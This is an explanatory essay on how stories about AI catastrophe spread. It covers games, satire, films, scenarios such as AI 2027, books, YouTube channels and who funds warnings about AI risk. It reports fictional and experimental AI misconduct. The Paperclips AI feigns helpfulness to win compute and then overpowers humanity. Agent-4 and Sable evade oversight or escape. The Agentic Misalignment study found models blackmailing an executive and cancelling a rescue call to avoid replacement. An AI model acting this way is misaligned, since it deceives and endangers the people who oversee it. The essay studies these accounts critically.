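*Universal Paperclips* opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". The player sells the clips, sets the price, and spends the money on wire and on machines that make clips automatically. In *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, Schmalzer (2019) compares this stage to *Lemonade Stand*, a 1979 game about running a small business, and argues that the resemblance lulls the player into trust.

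The player is the AI, and its human owners limit its computing power according to how far they trust it. 50 Years of Text Games' *2017*, an article on the game's history and design, lists some of the ways to earn trust, including a cure for male baldness, worth 20 points, and world peace, worth 12. Each good deed brings more computing power, which the AI can use for better marketing, stock trading and research into hypnosis. Eventually the player can release a fleet of "HypnoDrones", after which humanity is no longer an obstacle.

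Selling paperclips no longer matters after that. Drones gather matter, other drones turn it into wire and factories turn the wire into clips. The available matter is about 6 octillion grams, roughly the mass of the Earth. When that runs out, the player launches probes that copy themselves across the universe. Probes work better if the player trusts them with more independence, but some then drift away from the goal and start a war against the rest. The player has the same problem with the probes that the humans had with the player. The game ends when all the matter in the universe has become paperclips, about 30 septendecillion, or a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

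Lantz told Wired that an addictive game gives people direct experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". Players keep clicking even though they know the paperclips are pointless, which weakens one possible objection to Bostrom's example, that a truly intelligent machine would notice the pointlessness and stop. Yudkowsky spent some hours playing an early version and praised the way the AI builds its drones but waits to release them until it can't lose. The game has no long battle with the humans, because a clever system wouldn't start one that it might lose. A player who has spent an hour curing diseases to get more processors also learns that helpful behaviour can be a step in a plan, which is harder to get across in a sentence.

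The comparison is weaker than it feels. A player can close the browser, and 50 Years of Text Games treats the freedom to stop as part of the point. Players also chase the goal because they enjoy it, which is little evidence of whether a trained AI system would pursue a goal in the same way. The game also has no ending in which humanity survives. Wired's reporter got stuck before he could release the drones, and he couldn't advance until Lantz showed him how to cheat.

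The MetaFilter thread *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017) appeared within a day of the game's release. Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days and that most of them finished. 50 Years of Text Games later put the total at two million players. These figures indicate much more attention than the same number of views would, since finishing the game takes hours.

They still don't show what players came to believe. Vice described a player who became tearful as the last of the universe ran out and asked a friend to hold his hand. Several critics thought the game was really about capitalism, or about how games hook their players. Schmalzer reads it partly as being about how people and computers fail to understand each other. Lantz told Bailiwick Express that he was an optimist about AI. These are individual reactions or close readings, not experiments.

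### Parody

Satirical websites about AI risk copy the look of real organisations, but their targets vary. In 2025 Louis Barclay and an anonymous partner launched the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers. Its home page, *Who aligns the aligners?*, offers to merge every institute in the field into a "final AI center singularity". The page says researchers can't even agree whether a misaligned superintelligence will destroy humanity or "just enslave and torture us forever". The Verge's *Center for the alignment of ai alignment centers* reports that the swirling background spells out "bullshit" for visitors who stay for 30 seconds. Barclay stayed in character when the reporter spoke to him.

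Replacement.AI, also from 2025, poses as a company that openly wants to make people redundant. *Open Asteroid Impact*, an April Fools' joke, has a similar target. Linch explains in *Behind Open Asteroid Impact* that its fictional start-up plans to steer asteroids into the Earth for their minerals. The start-up presents itself as a safety project, arguing that more reckless competitors would otherwise get there first. Real AI companies have used the same argument to justify building systems they consider dangerous.

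Some of the jokes come from people close to those who worry about AI doom. *Introducing Deepgeek*, posted on an effective altruism forum, describes a chatbot trained on LessWrong comments and Yudkowsky interviews. It is meant to prevent users "from feeling even briefly optimistic about technology".

The asteroid joke spreads the warning, because readers find it funny only if they accept, at least for a moment, that building superintelligence might resemble dropping a rock on a city. The chatbot joke makes the people giving the warning look ridiculous. The Center does both, since a visitor who has never heard of AI alignment learns that thousands of people are working to prevent a catastrophe and that their field has too many institutes with similar logos.

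Stand-up comedy reaches people who would never visit such a site. In autumn 2026 the comedian Josh Johnson demanded that the experts "just say" how AI would kill everyone. The joke repeats the warning, but it also draws attention to the lack of a mechanism in short versions such as a p(doom) or a monster in a mask. Some listeners will look for an answer, while others will decide that there isn't one.

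Experiments on other subjects suggest that a joke can make a message seem less serious and still help spread it. Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne, in *All Joking Aside* (2007), studied comic monologues about social issues. Audiences were more inclined to dismiss a funny message as only a joke, but they also argued against it less. It is an open question whether jokes about extinction work the same way, because people already have opinions about most issues comedians cover, whereas a joke may be the first thing someone hears about AI doom.

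Comic material about AI can also become popular without carrying the warning. Shapira's Hollywood guests run a podcast with about 30,000 followers across their accounts. He says one of their clips, about ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins, drew a million views, and another, about a protest against AI at an animation festival, drew two million.

### Poems

Poetry has mostly reached the subject of AI doom through essays. Part II of Allen Ginsberg's *Howl* (1956) furiously addresses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children. Ginsberg identifies him with machinery, money and war. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) quotes Part II at length and uses Moloch to mean, more exactly, what happens when competition forces everybody to give up something they value because anyone who refuses falls behind. For example, if one fishing crew overfishes a lake, the others must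 do the same or go out of business, and soon there are no fish, even if nobody wanted that.

Applied to AI, "Moloch" is shorthand for the argument that each company might prefer to go slowly but races because it expects its rivals to hurry. The name is quicker to say than "a failure of coordination among competitors", and it gives people a villain to be angry with. It also makes the outcome sound like fate, and leaves out the treaties and laws that have sometimes ended such races. Alexander hoped that a superintelligence with human values might finally defeat Moloch, so his essay is not simply a doom narrative.

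Richard Brautigan's poem *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace* (1967) imagines a meadow where animals and computers live in harmony and people no longer have to work. Readers have long disagreed about whether he was sincere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the title of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, an optimistic account of what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace, from the poem. He left out "All Watched Over", the words that make the poem sound sinister to some readers.

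In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises at once. The letter gave few details of what had gone wrong. Sharma wrote that he hoped to study poetry, and he ended with William Stafford's *The Way It Is*, a short poem about holding on to a thread through life. The poem doesn't mention technology, but readers learned something about Sharma from it, and the contrast between an AI laboratory and a poetry degree made the story easy to retell.

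None of these poems is about an AI catastrophe, and all three poets died before ChatGPT existed. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a poem about AI doom going viral on its own. One reason may be that a poem is hard to alter without spoiling it, whereas anybody can add a speech bubble to a drawing. The closest thing to an exception is a prose pastiche of Lovecraft in hedonicescalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, which imagines Anthropic's model Claude Mythos visiting him in a dream in 1931.

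### Why people pass these works on

The best-tested explanation is emotion. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined nearly 7,000 New York Times articles and found that those that evoked awe, anger or anxiety were more likely to make the newspaper's most-emailed list, while sad ones were less likely to. In their experiments, evoking stronger emotion made people more willing to share. On this evidence, a story about extinction should spread further if it makes people anxious than if it makes them sad. The study predates most of these works, though, and emailing an article to a friend is different from posting a meme to strangers.

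Experiments also support the idea that people share things without believing them. Gordon Pennycook, Ziv Epstein and colleagues, in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021), asked some participants whether headlines were accurate and others whether they would share them. Participants were much better at telling true from false when they judged accuracy than when they chose what to share. Sharing a shoggoth meme therefore doesn't show that someone fears what it depicts. The ambiguity itself might help a meme spread, though this is conjecture, because a person who posts a joke about the end of the world can claim to have been serious or not, depending on how others respond.

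There is less evidence that memes spread because they signal group membership or are easy to alter. Goujon and Ricci document the badges and dozens of variants, but they infer people's motives from their posts. The shoggoth got its largest recorded response when Musk posted a version, so the reach of a few accounts may explain its spread better than any feature of the drawing.

Compression is the most intuitive explanation and the hardest to test by looking at successes, because plenty of short, striking ideas never spread. The same year Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, the developer Omar Rizwan entered another paperclip-maximizer game in a programming contest. Players also turned various materials into paperclips, but the game never became nearly as well known. The premise alone therefore can't explain Lantz's two million players. He also had a more absorbing design, a professional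 reputation and perhaps better luck.

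## How did scenarios, books and films about AI catastrophe reach a mass audience?

Several long works had already tried to explain how AI would kill everyone when the comedian Josh Johnson demanded that experts "just say" how. These works trace a path from present technology to disaster in more detail than a meme can hold. Most reached a large public only after someone condensed them into a trailer, a video retelling or an argument on social media.

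### *Slaughterbots* at the arms talks

The short film *Slaughterbots* (2017) is a clear case of researchers using fiction to influence a particular decision. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from new technology. He wanted to replace the *Terminator* picture of autonomous weapons with a more realistic one. The film isn't strictly an AI doom narrative, because people choose the targets and humanity survives.

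The film opens at a product launch, where an executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face, flies at it and sets off a small explosive charge. He tells the audience that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. At the end, Russell appears as himself and warns that the technology already exists.

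The film drew more than two million YouTube views within about two months. According to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), Russell screened it on 13 November 2017 at a side event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during a week of talks in Geneva, not in the formal session, although people often say simply that it was shown at the United Nations. Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, credits the film with a central part in the press coverage of the talks. She dates the start of serious media interest to 6 November, a week before the screening, when AI experts in Canada and Australia published open letters to their prime ministers. The institute's announcement, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017), presented the film and those letters as parts of one push for a ban.

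There is little sign that the screening affected the governments in the room. Brazil, Iraq and Uganda came out for a ban during the meeting, bringing the total to 22 countries, but Brazil and Iraq did so on the day of the screening, and governments normally settle such positions in advance. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed even a non-binding political agreement. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. The delegates agreed to talk for ten more days in 2018. The campaign had hoped for a finished treaty by the end of 2019 but didn't get one.

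Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, who chaired the talks, told delegates that "the robots are not taking over the world", according to Digital Trends' *‘Slaughterbots’ video is a real plea from scientists*. It is unclear whether he had the film in mind. Earlier in 2017, the organisers had cancelled a planned session of the talks because countries, above all Brazil, hadn't paid their dues.

The film was detailed enough for critics to test its claims. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that chicken wire would stop the drones and that a treaty wouldn't stop terrorists from building their own. Russell and three colleagues replied that the weapons could still cause mass destruction, because a single attacker can launch as many as he can buy. A Swiss government centre fired a three-gram charge at a model head and concluded that a real victim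 would be very unlikely to survive. This supports the film's claim that such a small charge could kill, but doesn't address Scharre's objection that the drones could be kept from reaching their targets.

The institute released a sequel before another round of UN talks in late 2021 (CHAI, *Future of Life Institute*, 2021). It passed two million views in just over a week, but those talks didn't lead to a ban either.

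### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* reached a vice president. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, published it online in April 2025. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned from OpenAI a year earlier because he thought the company was moving too fast to be safe. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander helped edit it.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI agents that write code and then uses them to speed up its own research. China steals one of the models. By the autumn of 2027 a system called Agent-4 does most of the research, faster than its supervisors can follow, and they find signs that it is working against them.

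At that point the reader chooses between two endings. In one, a committee of executives and officials keeps using Agent-4 because China is only months behind. Agent-4's successor gains influence over the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down and the company switches to systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

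The New York Times wrote about *AI 2027* on the day it came out, and Vox later reported that it was getting wide attention. In July 2025 the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours retold it in a video that runs about half an hour and got millions of views. Many of those viewers probably never opened the original, which takes hours to read.

US Vice President JD Vance reportedly read *AI 2027*. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. Some people who worry about AI risk thought *AI 2027* had failed, since Vance still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose a race. Others replied that it was remarkable for a vice president not to dismiss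 a pause outright, because Washington had treated every new technology as a contest with China for a decade.

Both readings give the scenario a lot of credit. Vance's answer shows what he thought after reading it, but nobody recorded his earlier views. He answered the question less than two months after publication, which shows that a work can reach a powerful person without going through public opinion.

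The scenario's dates have caused trouble for Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who described it as a planning tool and not a literal forecast. Even when it was published, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was a better guess than 2027 for the key breakthroughs. In January 2026 the business magazine Inc. nevertheless reported in a headline that he had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In the scenario, the extinction comes in 2030, and only in one of the endings.

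A date also lets anyone check a story against events, and the project has publicly checked its own. In December 2025 it wrote that fully automated AI research looked further off than it had first forecast. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. In April 2026, after rapid advances in AI programming tools, they moved their estimates back towards the original scenario.

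Each revision made news. The Guardian reported the delay under a headline about the possible destruction of humanity, so even news of a calmer forecast repeated the frightening claim. In July 2026 the project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a future that goes well because governments slow the research, force the laboratories to be more open and spread power more widely.

### What a dated story adds to an argument

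Someone can accept that a badly trained AI might seize power and still be unable to picture it. *AI 2027* describes how it could happen, with AI agents speeding up AI research until nobody can supervise them. Its characters include committee members who make a disastrous choice for reasons a reader can understand. It also sets its events soon enough to matter to someone deciding whether to have children or take out a mortgage.

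People also tend to rate a detailed story as more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes a story less likely, as Yudkowsky argued about films. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. Their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) describes a test of 115 professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. Half estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other half estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off.

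The typical estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together. Both events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because every future with both includes the break. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

The same arithmetic applies to a five-step story loosely based on the darker ending of *AI 2027*. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

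| Step | Chance of this step | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over most AI research | 80% | 80% |
| The leading system ends up with the wrong goals | 80% | 64% |
| Its owners see warning signs and keep using it | 80% | 51% |
| It gains control of industry and weapons | 80% | 41% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 80% | 33% |

Each step in the story looks likely, but the whole story will probably not happen. If each of five steps has a 60% chance, the full story has about an 8% chance. A reader who agrees with each step may still finish feeling that the story is about 80% likely.

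It is also a mistake to dismiss doom scenarios altogether because of this calculation, as critics sometimes do. The 33% is the chance of one route. If there were six mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the total would be 18%, even though every story was far-fetched. The calculation is a reason to doubt the story of OpenBrain and Agent-4, but a much weaker reason to doubt the general worry.

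It is uncertain how far the fallacy explains the success of *AI 2027*. Tversky and Kahneman used one-sentence scenarios, and a different group gave each of the two estimates. A story that takes hours to read has more chances to draw readers in, but it also gives them more chances to find a step they don't believe.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tried to get around this problem in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claim to know the outcome but not how it will come about, just as someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can safely predict that it will win.

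Yudkowsky and Soares start from the familiar worry that training can give a system the wrong goals. They add that training favours systems that pursue goals, because these do better at many tasks. They think it "vanishingly unlikely" that a superintelligence would end up wanting what people want. They argue that it would compete with people for resources both need, and that people would lose. They propose halting large-scale AI development everywhere, perhaps with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

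The middle of the book is nevertheless a story, about an AI called Sable that escapes from its developer and eventually wipes out humanity. Yudkowsky had complained for years about people who treat fiction as evidence, so including it is a concession to how readers think. The book presents Sable as one path among many, so a sceptic who finds the details absurd hasn't refuted the chess argument. But that argument assumes the hard part, that someone will build a machine as superior to people at everything as Stockfish is at chess.

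The book entered the New York Times best-seller lists dated 5 October 2025 for hardcover non-fiction and for print and e-books combined. The lists rank books by sales over one period and don't give the number of copies sold. Soares had asked supporters to order early, because advance orders help a new book onto such lists. The ranking therefore shows strong early sales, some of them to people who already agreed with the book. The audience at a Harvard event on the book was already far more worried about AI than AI researchers are.

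Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached people who would never buy the book. Several were enthusiastic. Tom Whipple, science editor of The Times, found the claims credible and hoped they were wrong, because he saw no way out. The Guardian made it a book of the day, and Booklist, a magazine for librarians, compared it to a fire alarm. Others were scathing. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, likened it to a Scientology manual. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called Yudkowsky and Soares sincere but "just wrong", and said they had made no scientific case.

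One of the more damaging reviews came from Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, the movement that has done most to support work on AI risk. Clara Collier, who takes the subject seriously, wrote that the book was less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and that it left premises unexplained.

Many reviewers enjoyed the book but rejected its conclusion. Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it extremely readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed. Ian Leslie wrote in The Observer that he had a lot of fun with it but wasn't convinced. Steven Levy of Wired wrote that his gut told him the scenarios were too bizarre to be true, but added, "I can't be sure they are wrong." He thought the proposed worldwide halt was even less plausible than the catastrophe. Ordinary readers can presumably also enjoy the book without believing it, so sales are a poor guide to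 how many people it persuaded.

The book's title probably spread furthest, because it states the whole thesis in six words and every hostile review had to print it. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, interviewed one of the book's two authors on his personal channel, though he leans towards thinking it silly that AI would kill everyone. In 2026, a Substack account in the name of the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home turned out to have posted about the book.

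### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) features people who disagree about AI. Its director, Daniel Roher, is about to become a father and wants to know what sort of world his child will live in. He interviews Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, technological optimists such as Peter Diamandis, and Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticise the industry for reasons that have little to do with extinction. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run three of the leading AI companies, also appear. "Apocaloptimist" refers to a mixture of dread and hope. Roher made the film with Charlie Tyrell, and its producers include Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*.

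The film had a release that few works on this subject get. It opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026, and Focus Features, part of Universal, released it in American cinemas on 27 March. The trailer has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

The film itself took $1.3 million at the box office. At roughly $13 a ticket, that is about 100,000 tickets, or one for every 58 views of the trailer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a trailer is free and takes a couple of minutes to watch, and the box office leaves out later home viewing. Studios also often pay to show trailers as advertisements, so some of the 5.8 million views may have come from people who weren't looking for it. Still, most people who came across *The AI Doc* in its first months saw only a short, dramatic selection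 from it. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that studies how AI systems can evade human control, features prominently in the trailer.

Critics were kinder to the film than to the book. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of the film's 57 reviews were positive, with an average rating of 7.4 out of 10. The percentage counts mildly approving reviews the same as raves. Metacritic's weighted average of ten reviews was 65 out of 100. The Rotten Tomatoes summary praises the film as balanced, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to persuade readers of a single conclusion, and reviewers mostly judged whether they had succeeded.

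### Two stories about economic collapse

Two texts from February 2026 spread faster than the book or the film, and neither was about extinction. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted an essay on X telling ordinary readers that AI was about to replace most work done on a screen. He argued that people displaced by earlier waves of automation could retrain for other work, as a factory worker could for an office job, but that AI keeps improving at whatever an office worker might retrain for. He cited Amodei's prediction that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and advised readers to get their finances in order.

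Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reports that within days the essay had 33 million views and 53,000 likes. That is about one like for every 620 views, and neither number measures how many people finished the long essay.

Much of the argument was about Shumer's motives. Tim Rice, the Washington bureau chief of the conservative Daily Wire, mocked him as someone who sells AI tools and tells people their only hope is to buy some. But Matt Walsh, a host at the same outlet, called Shumer's article really good and told his followers that the avalanche had already arrived. Jeffrey Bilbro, who edits the journal Front Porch Republic, dismissed it as "AI-generated word salad" from someone who stood to gain from the hype.

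The essay would have been useful publicity for an AI company whether or not Shumer meant it as an advertisement. His commercial interest is a good reason to check his claims against other sources, but it doesn't make them false. Harry Khachatrian, a software engineer and film critic, disputed the claims themselves, saying that AI could help with some of his work but could not replace senior engineers. His objection is stronger than the one about motives, though it is based on the tools available in a particular month and may become outdated.

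Megan McArdle of the Washington Post turned Bilbro's insult around, arguing that if a machine's word salad could persuade so many people that AI was the biggest upheaval since fire, they should expect more upheaval. Her reply is clever but proves less than it seems to. Chain letters have also persuaded many people, so a machine's ability to write a persuasive text doesn't show that it can do an accountant's job.

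The dispute over whether Shumer's essay was an advertisement also helped it spread. Critics linked to the essay or quoted it, which showed it to their own followers.

On Sunday 22 February the investment newsletter Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on a crash. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and the companies respond to weak sales by cutting costs with still more AI. Eventually well-paid people can't keep up with their mortgages. By the end, American unemployment is above 10% and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini presents the memo as a scenario, not a prediction.

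The next day the S&P 500 fell by about 1%. Shares in some companies the memo discusses, including the delivery firm DoorDash and the card company American Express, fell several times as much. Many news reports blamed Citrini.

Other news besides the memo could have moved share prices that Monday. President Trump had announced higher tariffs over the same weekend. On Monday, Anthropic promoted its model's ability to modernise programs in COBOL, an old computer language that many banks still depend on, and shares in IBM, which earns money from such systems, fell by about 13%. Investors had also been selling shares in software companies for weeks out of fear of AI. Because American stock markets are closed on Sundays, Monday's opening prices reflected the whole weekend's news at once, so timing alone can't separate the causes.

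A better test is to compare companies named in the memo with similar ones that aren't. A tariff on imports is an odd reason to sell shares in a food-delivery company, so DoorDash's fall fits the memo better than the trade news. It is reasonable to attribute part of the drop in a few shares to Citrini, but not the fall in the whole market, which was modest.

Even if the memo did move prices, that wouldn't show that investors believed it. A trader who thinks the story is nonsense may still sell if she expects everyone else to. Financial markets are unusual in that a story can measurably affect people who are only guessing at its effect on others.

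### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Some creators have found that one word in a title can determine how many people a story reaches. Drew Spartz runs Species, a YouTube channel about AI risk with more than 300,000 subscribers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he told a Berkeley gathering of video-makers whom AI safety groups want to recruit that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down, had flopped at first. He said he then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views.

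The detail is partly accurate. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm. In the main test, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair, and many models threatened to expose him. In a more extreme test, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most models cancelled it at least some of the time.

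The executive and the server room did not exist, and the researchers themselves described the set-up as extremely contrived. They had built it to find out whether a model would ever go that far, so they made the harmful choice the obvious way for it to survive. "Murder" would be a fair word if a person knowingly did that to another person, but a viewer who takes the title to mean that an AI has tried to kill somebody has been misled. "Blackmail" is misleading in the same way, although it would frighten fewer people.

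The anecdote doesn't prove that the new title caused the 10 million views. YouTube sometimes starts recommending a video long after its release, and Spartz has no copy with the old title for comparison. A fair test would show the two titles to random halves of the same audience and count the clicks. His explanation is still plausible, since a title is almost all that someone sees before deciding whether to watch.

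Spartz has since moved from industry news to narrative videos, some of which describe ways a superhuman AI could take over. He said that "telling stories" about disaster brings out "the most primal caveman emotion". Ladish, who spoke at the same event, had learned something similar from talking to strangers in bars and airports. They didn't know what recursive self-improvement was and had no reason to care, but when he told them he thought everyone might die, they asked him to go on.

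## Who pays for warnings about AI doom, and who gains from them?

The Berkeley gathering where Drew Spartz and Jeffrey Ladish gave their advice marked the end of the Frame Fellowship, a programme that pays experienced video-makers to cover AI. Donors who worry about AI catastrophe used to focus on elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that over the past decade they spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that urged leading institutions to take the danger seriously. Paying popular YouTube and TikTok creators is a newer strategy, and the sums are much smaller.

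### Fellowships, grants and sponsored videos

The call for applications to the first Frame Fellowship, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered ten "storytellers" eight weeks in San Francisco, with flights, housing, meals and a stipend. In return, 60% of what they published during those weeks had to deal with AI's effects on society. A video about automation at work counted, so they didn't have to mention extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, talks mostly about AI and jobs, and her audience is about 70% women.

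In *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, the fellowship's organisers count more than 260 pieces of content and estimate that these drew over seven million views. That is an average of about 27,000 each, though a few hits may account for most of the total. They also report that 60% of the fellows later got funding or contracts from groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Akshyae Singh, the fellowship's founder, lists ControlAI among its partners. A fellow who hopes for more work therefore has a reason to please likely sponsors, even if nobody tells her what to say. A second, ten-week programme began on 7 September 2026, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

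ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays to reach audiences that other people have built. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of Hank Green's science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million. SciShow's regular audience would probably have watched an episode about something else, so the sponsorship may not have brought in any extra viewers. ControlAI was paying to choose the subject, and it could do that with a presenter like Green, who mostly doesn't share its fears.

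The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots*, has funded 30 projects since it launched its media accelerator in 2025. The accelerator's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. On its *Digital Media Accelerator* page, the institute asks for creators who already have a following and says it is especially eager to fund people who will cover AI safety regularly. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news and a newsletter that explains research papers.

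The institute has also put $8 million into advertising in important American states, according to *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). In one advertisement, a mother talks about her child's suicide. That is an argument for regulating AI but not a doom narrative, so at most part of the $8 million went to stories about extinction.

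Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the largest donor in the field, invited applications for books, documentaries, YouTube videos and podcasts in *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. A proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund would pay small creators about $100 for a short video that gets between 5,000 and 50,000 views in its first week, or $2 to $20 per thousand views. The proposal is appealing because a hundred creators would try more approaches than one large channel. But paying by the view also rewards alarming titles, such as Spartz's "murder".

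### What a dollar buys

The most detailed attempt to work out whether such videos are worth the money is by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They estimated how many minutes people had spent watching each channel, weighted those minutes by quality and divided by the cost. The formula for what they call quality-adjusted viewer minutes is

views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

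The audience weight is 1 for a randomly chosen person and higher for someone with more influence or a promising career. An audience of only the US president might get a weight of a billion. Fidelity is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with an average minute by Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants people to hear. Where creators hadn't supplied data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed the average viewer watches a third of a video. They counted unpaid work as a cost and subtracted advertising income.

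They concluded that a good AI safety channel produces roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, and compared this with other ways to buy attention.

| Way to buy attention | Minutes per dollar | Weighted for quality? |
|---|---|---|
| A good AI safety channel | 150–300 | Yes |
| Paying people the average world wage to watch | 10 | No |
| Paying YouTube to promote an existing video | About 8 | No |
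| A Super Bowl advertisement | 24 | Yes, tripled because the viewers are mostly American |

The comparison favors the channels, largely because it weights viewing time by quality. For example, Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million and that viewers had watched them for 31.6 million minutes. That is about 32 minutes per dollar, four times what paying YouTube for promotion would get. The original spreadsheet then gave Miles a combined quality weight of about 12, which raised the figure to about 380.

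That weight came largely from an informal survey in which Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers. All of them thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos, which is some evidence that he has changed people's careers. But Abramovitch met about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco workspace called Mox and at a regular social evening, and he conceded that this skewed the answers towards the local AI safety scene. The survey was unlikely to include people who had watched Miles and gone into other fields.

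The raw numbers were also unreliable. Michaël Trazzi, who runs the channel The Inside View, commented that the estimate of his TikTok minutes was about a tenth of the true figure. Correcting it raised his result from 18 minutes per dollar to 160. He also pointed out that people watch only about 12% of his most popular podcasts, far below the assumed third. Abramovitch replied that he had asked Trazzi for minutes but received only view counts.

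Chen had a stake in the answer. Chen introduced the estimate by writing that some of the most popular projects at Manifund, his funding organisation, were AI safety videos, and that it might run a fellowship for creators at Mox. Mox later pitched a three-month paid fellowship for 20 people as "attention arbitrage", at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar. Chen was open about this interest and published the spreadsheet, which let Trazzi find the errors.

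Lucia, another commenter, objected that the formula measures people watching videos rather than change in the world. It also has no separate term for accuracy, so a misleading title that brings in more viewers can raise a channel's score.

The formula leaves out the share of viewers whom a video persuades, which greatly affects the cost of changing someone's answer. If, for illustration, each viewer watches for ten minutes, Miles's 32 unweighted minutes per dollar means that a dollar reaches about three people. If the video shifts 5% of them, it costs about $6 to change one person's answer. If it shifts 0.5%, the cost is over $60, and if viewers already agreed before watching, the spending changes no one's answer.

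### Hossenfelder's refusal

On 5 September 2026 the German physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who has a large following on YouTube, published a video about being offered money to say that AI will kill everyone. According to Huxiu, the offer came from a lobbying group that wouldn't say who was funding it. The group had already written a script, chosen the papers she should cite and decided how frightened she should look. She turned the offer down. She also said that people pay for optimistic videos about AI in the same way, and that creators rarely disclose either kind of deal.

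Hossenfelder doesn't identify the payer, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the known funders was involved. She also describes something rather different from the Future of Life Institute's accelerator, which invites creators to propose their own ideas.

The physicist who blogs as 4gravitons (2026) thinks Hossenfelder was the wrong person to offer a grant for AI videos. *Everybody Who Isn't "Viewers Like You"* compares such grants with those that support children's television in the United States. Foundations and government departments fund those programmes because they want children to learn particular things, and few people object. A journalist, by contrast, can accept money for travel but not for reaching a conclusion. In 4gravitons's view, a YouTuber who simply teaches could take a sponsor's money, but Hossenfelder's audience wants her own judgement of other people's ideas, and the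 money would spoil that.

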